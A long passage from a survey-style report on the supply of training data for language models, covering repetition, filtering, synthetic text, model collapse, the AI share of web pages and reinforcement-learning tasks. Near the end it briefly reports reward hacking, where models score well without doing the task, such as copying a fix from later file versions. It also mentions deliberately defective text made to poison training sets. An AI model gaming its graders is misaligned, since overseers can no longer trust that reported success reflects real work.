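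2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the total number of tokens processed. This was four or five passes for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for one trained on 300. The 2023 formula puts the same point at about 25 passes. The new figures may be somewhat too pessimistic, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay.

Chai and Xiong also cleared up a disagreement among earlier studies over whether larger models tolerate less repetition. They found that a larger model is more prone to overfitting only if its text does not grow with it. When they trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the text in proportion to the model, the best number stayed close to 4 at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In both cases,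 the harm from repetition depended on R × N/U, the same combination that appears in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty.

The order in which text is repeated also matters. Training on each portion many times in a row before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a very large increase, compared with going through the whole collection once per pass. Code tolerated less repetition than prose. In the experiments where the amount of text grew with the model, twelve passes over web text still gave better models than one pass, but twelve passes over code gave much worse ones.

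In practice, developers often repeat only their scarcest good text and mix it with fresh web pages. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, tested this with code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text. Counted once, this text made up 2.5 to 10 percent of the training set, and the researchers repeated it up to seven times. Mathematics worked best at about five repetitions and the other three at fewer. The best number hardly changed with the amount of unique text, and it rose slightly with model size as long as the number of tokens per parameter stayed the same. A developer can therefore find a safe number of repetitions for a large model by testing a small one.

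### Do diffusion models need less text?

Nearly all large language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in a random share of hidden tokens in each passage, using the text on both sides. Different tokens are hidden on each pass, so repeating a passage gives the model a new prediction task. This should make repetition more useful, and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reported that it does.

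In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used more than 21,000 training runs to measure how much repetition diffusion models can take before they overfit. Diffusion models do overfit eventually, but very late. Their formula, extrapolated to a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion unique tokens, implies that the model could go through the text about 1,100 times before its loss began to rise. Such a run would take about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4, which is a far larger model. When text is plentiful, diffusion is at a disadvantage. With a single pass and equal compute, the best diffusion model needs two to five times as much text as the best autoregressive one.

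Much of the reported advantage of diffusion models seems to come from a weak comparison. The earlier experiments used the customary weight decay for both diffusion and autoregressive models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* repeated the comparison with 100 million unique tokens and models of 257 million parameters. With the customary weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the autoregressive model's loss was slightly lower, 3.42 against 3.48. The method for measuring a diffusion model's loss gives only an upper limit, so the two may well be equally good.

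Hiding tokens can still help an ordinary model a little. In the same paper, training autoregressive models to predict the next token from both the normal text and a copy with random tokens hidden lowered the loss at every size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, by 0.03 for the largest. This gain came on top of the gain from strong weight decay and was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, but the method needs extra computation at each training step.

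### What filtering gains

The alternative to repetition is to use text that a filter would reject, and how useful that text is depends on how well the filter works. Apple's study evaluated a modern filter that starts from the questions in standard tests of language models. A program converts these questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. A document scores high if it is among the closest matches to at least one question. A simple, fast classifier then learns to recognise high-scoring documents and sorts the whole collection, which would be far too large for the first method.

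The study covered over 500 models trained on text selected in different ways. On average, models trained on the top tenth chosen by the study's method needed only about a fifth of the compute to do as well on the ten targeted tests as models trained on all of RefinedWeb. Selecting text with the classifier behind DCLM-Baseline, which was not built around those tests, achieved a little over half of that gain. On a second web collection, the study's method saved about 90 percent of the compute on a school science test, but less than half on a test of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to.

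Some of the "worse" text that filtering removes is useful for other tasks. Models trained on text selected for the ten tests did slightly worse on other tests than models trained on DCLM-Baseline.

### Why the best filter loosens with more compute

A strict filter leaves little text. This does not matter with a small compute budget, because the model cannot train on all the available text anyway and should use only the best. With a large budget, the model trains on the filtered text repeatedly and learns less from each pass, until it would learn more from slightly worse text it has not seen. Goyal and colleagues showed this in 2024 for models that learn to match images with their captions. They concluded that a developer with more compute should filter such data less strictly, according to *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025).

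The Apple study found the same pattern for language models, even though its models read each text only once. It compared filters that kept 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of a collection. The strictest was best at 10^20 FLOP, keeping 10 percent was best at around 10^22, and keeping 30 percent was best at 10^23. The trend roughly followed

F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25,

where F is the percentage to keep. Repetition cannot explain this, so larger models must also be better at learning from untidy text. The shift was much slower when the study kept the size of the model fixed and only trained it for longer.

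Researchers disagree somewhat about how strong this trend is. Nait Saada and colleagues varied the strictness of a classifier filter across a range of model sizes and training lengths, and saw no clear trend once they allowed for random variation between runs. They suspect that the Apple result depends on extrapolation.

### Repeating good text against adding worse text

Fang and colleagues compared ten passes over part of DCLM-Baseline with a single pass over ten times as much text from RefinedWeb, which is less strictly filtered. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and processed 252 billion tokens. With the customary weight decay, ten passes scored 0.489 on an average of 22 tests, against 0.550 for a single pass over fresh text of the same quality. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 0.523, which was enough to beat the single pass over RefinedWeb. In this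 range, then, repeating good text is better than adding worse text. When text is much scarcer than compute, Fang and colleagues expect that a few passes over RefinedWeb would probably beat a great many over DCLM-Baseline.

A developer can combine the two options within one collection. Fang and colleagues also varied the number of copies of each document according to its quality. When they had only about twice as much text as they needed, they got the best results by including the best documents up to four times and the weaker ones less often.

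Mohri and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which compute is practically unlimited and the developer does not filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text. They trained models of many sizes on each version for as long as it helped. They measured the loss on three cleaner collections, so the test did not favour raw web pages.

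The unfiltered text gave the worst models when compute was low, but the best when there was enough compute and the model had at least 330 million parameters. Strictly filtered text ran out very early in these experiments. The DCLM-Baseline filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a long training run goes through hundreds of times. The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered text, however long they trained.

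Mohri and colleagues then added deliberately bad text. Documents made of random strings of letters hurt small models but did less damage to larger ones. Ordinary web pages with their words in random order even improved the larger models after enough training. Such a page still shows which words occur together, so a model can learn that "France", "capital" and "Paris" are connected if they often turn up on the same page.

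False text is more dangerous than messy text, since a model trained on many pages saying that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that it is. To see how common false text is, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model sort them. Most pages neither supported nor contradicted the right answer, but those that supported it were at least ten times as common as those that contradicted it. This was a small check, but it suggests that most of the text filters reject is irrelevant or badly written, and that little of it is harmful.

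### From small models to the largest ones

All of these experiments used a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a leading model. The largest run in Fang and colleagues' comparison took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1/26,000 of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, and most of the others were far smaller. Most of the experiments measured only how well a model predicts text, and none followed the models through post-training.

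The best-supported finding is that repeating text a few times is useful. Every study finds that a second pass is almost as good as fresh text, and Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model lost very little with four passes. Villalobos and colleagues' forecast assumed that repetition triples the stock of usable text, which is within this range.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are the main dissenters. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and found that the most a developer can gain from repetition shrinks as models grow. In their formula, the constant R* of the 2023 law becomes

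R* = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41.

With their value of K and 20 unique tokens per parameter, repeating the text endlessly adds at most four times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters, and at most twice for one with 3 billion. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, it would add only 14 percent. If that were right, repetition would barely help the leading laboratories.

There are two reasons to doubt the figure of 14 percent. Chai and Xiong, who found that size hardly matters when text grows with the model, point out that Qin and colleagues infer the value of repeated text from a fitted curve. Where that curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the loss produces a large error in the estimated amount of text. Qin and colleagues' formula also does badly on the largest direct test. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model with four passes, it implies a loss about 2 percent higher than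 with fresh text, but the measured difference was 0.5 percent. The training text and settings differed, so this test is not conclusive, but it suggests that 14 percent is much too low.

Strong weight decay and ensembles are harder to judge at large scale because nobody has published a test with trillions of tokens, but the compute they would need can be estimated. If a developer used 1,100 times the compute-optimal amount on the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, as Kim and colleagues did on their 200 million, the run would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or ten times the estimate for Grok 4. For the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text on the web, it would take about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. These methods are therefore more likely to be used first on small, valuable collections, such as mathematics or medical text, than on the whole web.

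Mohri and colleagues estimated how much compute it would take for training on all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, unfiltered, to give better results than training on the filtered text of RefinedWeb. The larger the collection, the more compute this takes. For a model of 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text became better at about one pass with a collection of 670 million tokens, three passes with 2 billion and ten with 10 billion. Two ways of extending this trend both gave about 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach that level in about 2030.

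The Apple formula concerns a milder choice, how much to keep of a collection that has already had a first cleaning. According to the formula, it is best to keep all of it at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. This, too, is an extrapolation, from models trained with less than a hundredth of that compute. If both estimates are roughly right, the largest developers should still remove obvious rubbish, but they no longer need a strict filter as well, and they can train on the remaining text several times. Four passes through RefinedWeb alone would then supply about 100 trillion tokens, although part of it is already repeated because it contains many near-duplicates.

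Mohri and colleagues' results apply to web pages from before 2023, few of which were written by AI. They expect AI to have written a larger share of newer pages, but do not know whether that will make unfiltered text less useful.

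## Does text written by AI relieve the shortage or spoil the supply?

Machine-written text gets into training sets in two ways. Developers generate synthetic data on purpose, choosing its source material, style and share of the training set. Other AI text comes from the web, where people publish what chatbots write and crawlers collect it along with everything else. A developer can leave out a synthetic dataset that makes a model worse, but AI-written web pages are much harder to exclude because nobody can reliably identify them.

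### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model trains on the output of the one before. They called the result model collapse. Early in the collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original data, and later its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

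The main cause is chance, because any finite sample misses some rare things. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain village, and a perfect model writes a million documents. The chance that none of them mentions the village is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or 37 percent. If that happens, the next model never reads about the village, so neither it nor any later model can write about it. A topic that appears in one document in 10,000 would turn up about 100 times and is practically safe, so rare cases vanish first. A model too simple to fit the data exactly, or an imperfect training procedure, can speed up the loss.

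Variety shrinks for a similar reason. Shumailov and colleagues proved this for a bell curve. Suppose you draw a sample from the curve, estimate the curve's mean and variance (a measure of spread), draw a new sample of the same size from the estimated curve, and repeat. Each estimate is right on average, but the errors multiply, so the variance eventually falls to zero. For example, an estimate 50 percent too high followed by one 50 percent too low leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. The table shows how much variance typically remains.

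| Sample size | Variance left after 20 generations | Variance left after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 82% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 90% |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk of the model's parameters. Larger samples make each step shorter. With trillions of tokens, common facts and phrases would survive many generations, but some facts are always rare enough to be at risk.

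To test the idea on language, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of every 64-token passage, and the next generation trained on these continuations. Models trained this way without any of the original articles got clearly worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more about churches, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, the models got only slightly worse.

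This design was harsher than normal practice because each generation discarded most or all of the earlier text, and the training set never grew. The models also generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which probably reduced variety from the first generation on.

### Adding new text to the old

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether it matters if model-written text replaces the old training data or is added to it. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The loss on the original stories rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when they were added. Larger training sets alone did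 not explain this, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the training set grew at the same rate but contained no original stories.

A simple linear model shows why. Suppose each round of fitting adds one unit of squared error. With replacement, every model inherits all the earlier errors, so the total after n rounds is n. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Its random error therefore shifts the fit by only 1/n as much, which adds 1/n² to the squared error. The total is

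1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds the error is 10 units with replacement and 1.55 with accumulation.

Accumulation is closer to what developers do, because they keep their old crawls. Mohri and colleagues counted roughly 240 trillion tokens in Common Crawl's pages from before 2023, and nothing published later will change those tokens. In an experiment with pictures of faces, however, the error still rose slowly under accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

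### How much contamination does harm

Much of the later dispute depends on what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit. A model can avoid that and still be worse than one trained only on human text. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), this happens under accumulation because synthetic data comes to make up too much of the training set. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that some researchers think accumulation only delays collapse.

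In the most pessimistic result, Dohmatob and colleagues found in 2024 that synthetic text could do harm even when it made up only 1 percent of the training data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, point out that the theory behind this result uses highly simplified models and the language experiment used a 124-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories.

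Some theoretical results are more optimistic, under certain conditions. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) concludes that models can keep improving while synthetic content is common, as long as enough good original content keeps arriving. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable if the share of real data is high enough. Neither result establishes what percentage of a real web crawl can safely be synthetic.

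Kang and colleagues ran the most realistic test so far. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens, with varying amounts of synthetic text. Web text rewritten by a model did no visible harm, but textbook-like text a model wrote from scratch raised the loss, much as the theory of collapse predicts. The effect of synthetic text depends on its kind as well as its amount. They tested only one generation, so slow damage over several generations remains possible.

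### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 24 percent of the pages in the latest snapshot contain text that AI wrote or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

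Other measurements differ widely. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found a much lower share among English pages. Studies of newly published text give higher figures. One used the Internet Archive and is covered in The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Another, by the company Graphite, is covered in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

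| Measurement | Pages covered | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, published since ChatGPT's release | over a third |
| The Decoder | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Axios | New English articles, early 2025 to early 2026 | about half |

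All of these figures depend on detectors, programs that recognise AI text by its wording and statistical patterns. Visokay and colleagues measured their main detector's false alarms on pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text online. It wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English pages, and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. On test collections of fully AI-written text, it caught about 73 percent of the English samples but only 36 percent of those in other languages. In its simplest form, the correction for these errors is

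true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If the detector flags 27 percent of English pages, for example, the true share is about (27 − 4.5) ÷ (73 − 4.5) = 33 percent. Visokay and colleagues extended this calculation by adding a second detector and allowing for differences between kinds of pages.

Bestvater and colleagues used the same main detector but did not correct for the text it missed. Their cut-off flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, according to the Pew Research Center. Applying the formula with the detection rate of 73 percent would raise their estimate only from 10 percent to about 13. The stricter cut-off probably also misses more of the lightly edited pages, which would explain part of the remaining gap. The true share of English pages with AI text is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three. Axios' *AI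 writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Graphite's detector had a false-alarm rate of 4.2 percent. That is too low to change Graphite's result much.

Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has been level since early 2025. The AI share of the whole web could still be growing, because new pages are being added to a large stock of older ones.

AI text is most common on commercial sites and on obscure ones. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 29.5 percent on .com domains and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov domains. It was 27.5 percent on the sites with the fewest important links from other sites, and 11.6 percent on the few hundred most central ones, such as the Internet Archive and the European Union's site.

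Contamination by AI-written text hardly changes when the supply of human text will run out. If a quarter of the usable stock were machine-written and developers excluded it, training sets growing 2.4-fold a year would exhaust the stock only about four months earlier. The greater risk is that developers train on the machine-written text without recognizing it.

### What filters catch

Developers could run a detector over their crawls, but it would remove only part of the AI text. With the error rates above, about 33 of every 100 English pages would contain AI text. The detector would remove 24 of these, along with 3 human-written pages. Of the 73 pages left, 9 (about 12 percent) would still contain AI text.

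The usual quality filters do not check for AI text, and some may favour it. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the classifier behind the DCLM-Baseline collection was trained to recognise good text partly from instructions and answers written by AI, so fluent, well-organised chatbot prose may score well. *SynthSentry* (2026) argues that developers should measure contamination before training, because they will not notice it by inspecting the text.

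*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested standard filters on text that opponents of AI produce to spoil training sets. One source, Poison Fountain, supplies deliberately defective text that looks like technical documentation. The DCLM-Baseline filters let through 0.1 percent of it, the filters for the FineWeb collection 13 percent, and the filters for C4, an older collection, 51 percent. The filters rejected text because of its format and did not detect its errors. A classifier for educational value scored it higher than ordinary FineWeb pages. Filters did better against tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages, and let through at most 6.7 percent of that text.

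The safest way to avoid AI text is to use pages archived before late 2022, but these contain nothing about later events, products or discoveries. To cover those, developers have to use newer web pages, some of which contain AI text, or obtain text from publishers and other sources they trust.

### Three ways to make training text

In textbook-like generation, a strong model takes a list of topics and writes lessons, stories or exercises about them, largely from what it already knows. Microsoft's first Phi model, from 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on a collection of about 7 billion tokens, of which about 1 billion were synthetic and the rest filtered web text. Tramel, a researcher at Nvidia, reports in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026) that the model rivalled others ten times larger on a programming test. By Phi-4 in 2024, the synthetic text had grown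 to about 400 billion tokens. The method is hard to extend to trillions of tokens, because nobody can list everything a model ought to know and because the text repeats the generator's gaps and mistakes.

Rephrasing starts from an existing document, so a smaller model can do it. In Tramel's example, a web page states that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019 and that solar power supplied nearly a fifth of it. The rewritten version gives the same facts in different words. Other prompts turn pages into summaries, tutorials, or questions and answers. Because the topics come from the web, the rewritten text keeps the variety that textbook-like generation tends to lose.

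Rephrasing also makes repetition more useful. Different versions of a page share only their content, so a model is less likely to memorise the exact words. According to Tramel, the Chinese company Moonshot found that training once on each of ten rephrased versions worked at least as well as training ten times on a single version.

A program can check synthetic text in code and much of mathematics, but it can't check whether an essay on the causes of a war is right. For code, a model writes several solutions to a programming task, a program runs them against tests, and the developer keeps only those that pass. This removes many errors before they reach the next model. Such checking also underlies reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) describes it as a common feature of successful uses of synthetic data.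 Nvidia has published 340 billion tokens of synthetic code, some of it translated from one programming language into another.

Developers already use these methods on a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest Trinity model, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them to process each token. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models: about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web pages, 1 trillion of non-English text and 0.8 trillion of code. If all of these went into this model's 20-trillion-token mixture, about 40 percent of the mixture was synthetic. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens from that mixture, which would include about 7 trillion synthetic ones.

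Generating text also takes computation, but only about a third as much per token and parameter as training on it. Tramel estimates that generating 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 15 percent of the compute for training an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens.

### What the pretraining experiments found

Two other studies measured the benefits of synthetic text in detail. *BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) tested the company's own rephrasing methods, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared many kinds of rephrasing.

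| Study | Model parameters | Training tokens | Synthetic share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | up to 3 billion | up to 200 billion | 33% | 5 to 10 times faster to the same loss |
| *BeyondWeb* | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 57.4% on 14 tests, against 50.7% |
| *BeyondWeb* | 3 billion | 180 billion | 40% | 60.8%, against 53.5% |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 180 billion | 40% | 63.7%, against 56.6% |
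| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 21 billion | 60–80% | 16.8 points on 12 tests, against 13.8 |

The size of the gain depends on the text used for comparison. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web pages, which are easy to improve on. *BeyondWeb* compared its text with a lightly cleaned web collection but rephrased documents from a carefully selected one, so part of its gain probably comes from the selection. At 8 billion parameters, its advantage was 7.1 points over the web collection but 2.6 over Nvidia's synthetic text, which also started from selected documents. DatologyAI also sells data curation, so it has an interest in a good result. Niklaus and colleagues made a stricter comparison, with the well-filtered DCLM collection.

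Rephrased text works best when mixed with ordinary text. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web pages. Niklaus and colleagues found that models trained only on rewritten tutorials scored 12.3 points, compared with 14.3 when half the text was ordinary web pages. The web pages mainly restored everyday language and common sense, which tables and question-and-answer formats convey poorly.

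The studies disagree about the best share of rephrased text in training data. Kang and colleagues put it at about 30 percent, while Niklaus and colleagues' models did best with 60 to 80 percent. Much of the difference may come from what they measured. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues used tests of knowledge, reading and arithmetic. The rewritten pages in the second study often had a format similar to the tests, and Niklaus and colleagues warn that part of the gain may reflect this similarity. Their synthetic text also lowered scores on two tests of common sense.

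Textbook-like text did much worse. Kang and colleagues found that a mix of one-third textbook-like text and two-thirds web pages was better than web pages alone only after about 20 billion tokens of training. This advantage seemed to shrink as models grew. For small models and small training sets, the best share of textbook-like text was often below 5 percent.

For a developer short of good text, the most useful finding is that rewriting can recover usable text from pages a filter would reject, without new writing by people. Niklaus and colleagues took pages with very low scores for educational value and had a small model rewrite them as tutorials. A half-and-half mixture of these tutorials and good web pages scored 13.0 points, compared with 11.8 for good pages alone and 8.8 for the original poor pages alone.

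The model that generates the text need not be large. Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit from generators with more than 1 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues saw none beyond 8 billion. Variety in the output mattered more. One small model followed the instructions perfectly but began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with the same word. Another finished only 68 percent of its mathematical solutions, but models trained on its more varied output performed better.

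These controlled experiments stop at 8 billion parameters. Trinity Large, a much larger model, was trained on trillions of synthetic tokens and works well, but its developers did not train a version without synthetic data, so the size of the benefit at that scale is unknown.

### Facts that nobody has recorded

Rephrasing a source cannot add facts to it. A model can restate California's electricity figures in a hundred ways, but if nobody had measured the solar share, none of the versions could supply it. Rephrasing also cannot reveal the result of an experiment nobody has run, or how an experienced nurse recognises a patient who is about to get worse, if no one has described it. A model asked to write about such things has to guess, and its guesses then become training data. As Kang and colleagues note, the developers of Phi-4 acknowledged that textbook-like data can lack factual grounding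 and lead models to make things up.

Synthetic text is more useful for teaching models facts that people have recorded but that rarely appear in training data. Tramel cites a 2025 experiment in which a model rewrote source texts as timelines, concept maps and memory aids. After training on this material, a model with 8 billion parameters recalled rare facts as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. Models can also use existing knowledge to produce new results that a computer can check, such as proofs and programs.

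New observations still have to come from people or instruments. If people publish fewer observations because they leave the writing to chatbots, the supply of new facts will shrink even as the amount of text grows. Someone quoted by Axios asked what would fuel future models if people stopped "creating knowledge that is independent of these models".

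## Can models improve on data other than existing web text?

Developers can also train models on tasks that a program can grade, work they commission from experts, archives that are not freely available online, and images, sound and video. Images and video may rival the web's text in volume. Expert-made tasks provide very few tokens but can teach skills that people have hardly written about.

### Learning from graded attempts

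Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check the answers, but not written solutions. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models this way. The models tried different approaches to mathematical and programming problems, and each attempt received 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one. DeepSeek-R1 also had a stage of training under human supervision, but R1-Zero did not. According to Nature Asia, R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics test and R1-Zero 77.9 percent, so human supervision made little difference to that score.

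The training repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. An attempt may be a written argument, or a long series of actions such as running code and clicking buttons.
2. A grader scores each attempt. It may be a set of software tests, a comparison with a known answer, or another language model applying a marking scheme.
3. An algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so.

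In a common version, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same task:

A = r − r̄,

where r is the attempt's score and r̄ is the average score of the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing.

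In reinforcement learning, the model writes nearly all the text it learns from. A page of instructions can lead to 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, or 32 million tokens. But a right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, so this method teaches facts very slowly. It works best for strengthening methods that a pretrained model already tries occasionally. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major capability gains of the preceding months to more computation for reinforcement learning. If they are right, models can keep improving for some time on a fixed collection of text, provided developers have suitable tasks.

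### Why hard tasks are scarce

Most existing problems are of little use for training a strong model. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gathered about 78,000 openly available mathematics problems and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b attempt each one eight times. It solved about 81 percent of them every time and 6 percent never, so it could learn only from the 12 percent it solved some of the time. In a smaller experiment, training on the 862 useful problems in a sample of 6,922 produced a better model than training on the whole sample. As models improve, problems that once separated good attempts from bad ones become too easy, so the supply of useful tasks shrinks even if text does not run out.

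Very hard tasks fail for the opposite reason. The table shows how likely a group of attempts is to contain at least one success.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |

For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that build training tasks for them. Several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time.

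A developer can make a harder task usable by paying for more attempts, but this soon gets expensive. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) values an attempt of 500,000 tokens at $7.50, based on xAI's price of $15 per million tokens for Grok 4. At that price, a group of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task in five training runs costs $2,400. If the model succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, each success takes about 1,000 attempts, which cost $7,500.

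Erdil and colleagues conclude that developers should spend a few thousand dollars on making each task, because a poor task wastes the computation. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks. xAI's price also probably exceeds what the computation costs xAI. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were lower, between $200 and $2,000 per task, though in rare cases complex software tasks cost $20,000.

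Good graders are as hard to make as good problems. Models often find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program may find the repair in a later version of the same files. *UI-Mate* (2026), on training models to operate computers, requires every grader to return 0 for the starting state and 1 for a correct final state. This catches broken graders, but a grader can pass and still check something other than the assigned task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives an example from software proofs, where a computer confirms that a program meets a stated specification. Some specifications were so weak that a model could meet them without writing the intended program.

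Developers can get more out of the tasks they have, for example by giving partial credit. The training tasks in *T1* (2026) contain many separate checks, and the model earns reward for each one it passes, so attempts that all fall short can still differ in score.

Lu and colleagues make new training problems from ones that are too hard. A strong model breaks a hard problem into simpler parts, writes new and harder versions of those parts, and combines them into problems that need the same kind of reasoning. The researchers keep the problems that the model in training solves sometimes but not always. Further training on these raised gpt-oss-120b's average on eight mathematics tests from 61.2 to 69.8 percent. Training on the original 78,000 problems added only 1.1 points, and training on the best selection from them added 5.8. In finance, the method turned 340 expert-curated questions into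 more than 14,000 problems, which raised a small model's scores on two tests by 6.9 and 2.4 points.

The method is limited, however, because it discards any starting problem that none of the strong models can solve. A developer whose model is already the strongest can use it to make that model more reliable, but would still need people to supply problems the model can't solve, along with the answers.

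### Work commissioned from experts

AI developers used to hire people mainly to label data and compare chatbot answers. They now also buy tasks, graders and simulated workplaces. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model works in a copy of a spreadsheet program. It must turn raw figures into a table of revenue by region, and a grader compares the result with a reference solution. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive use of a task or environment costs four to five times as much. The first tasks were in mathematics and programming, but office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records was a fast-growing category when Barber and Denain did their interviews.

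Mercor, a company founded in 2023, supplies lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers who assess models' answers and help improve them. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of this came from developers of AI models, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article based on a financial document that The Information had seen. In June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year.

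Investors expect this growth to last. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, though he has an incentive to tell investors so. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company is also seeking customers among Chinese developers.

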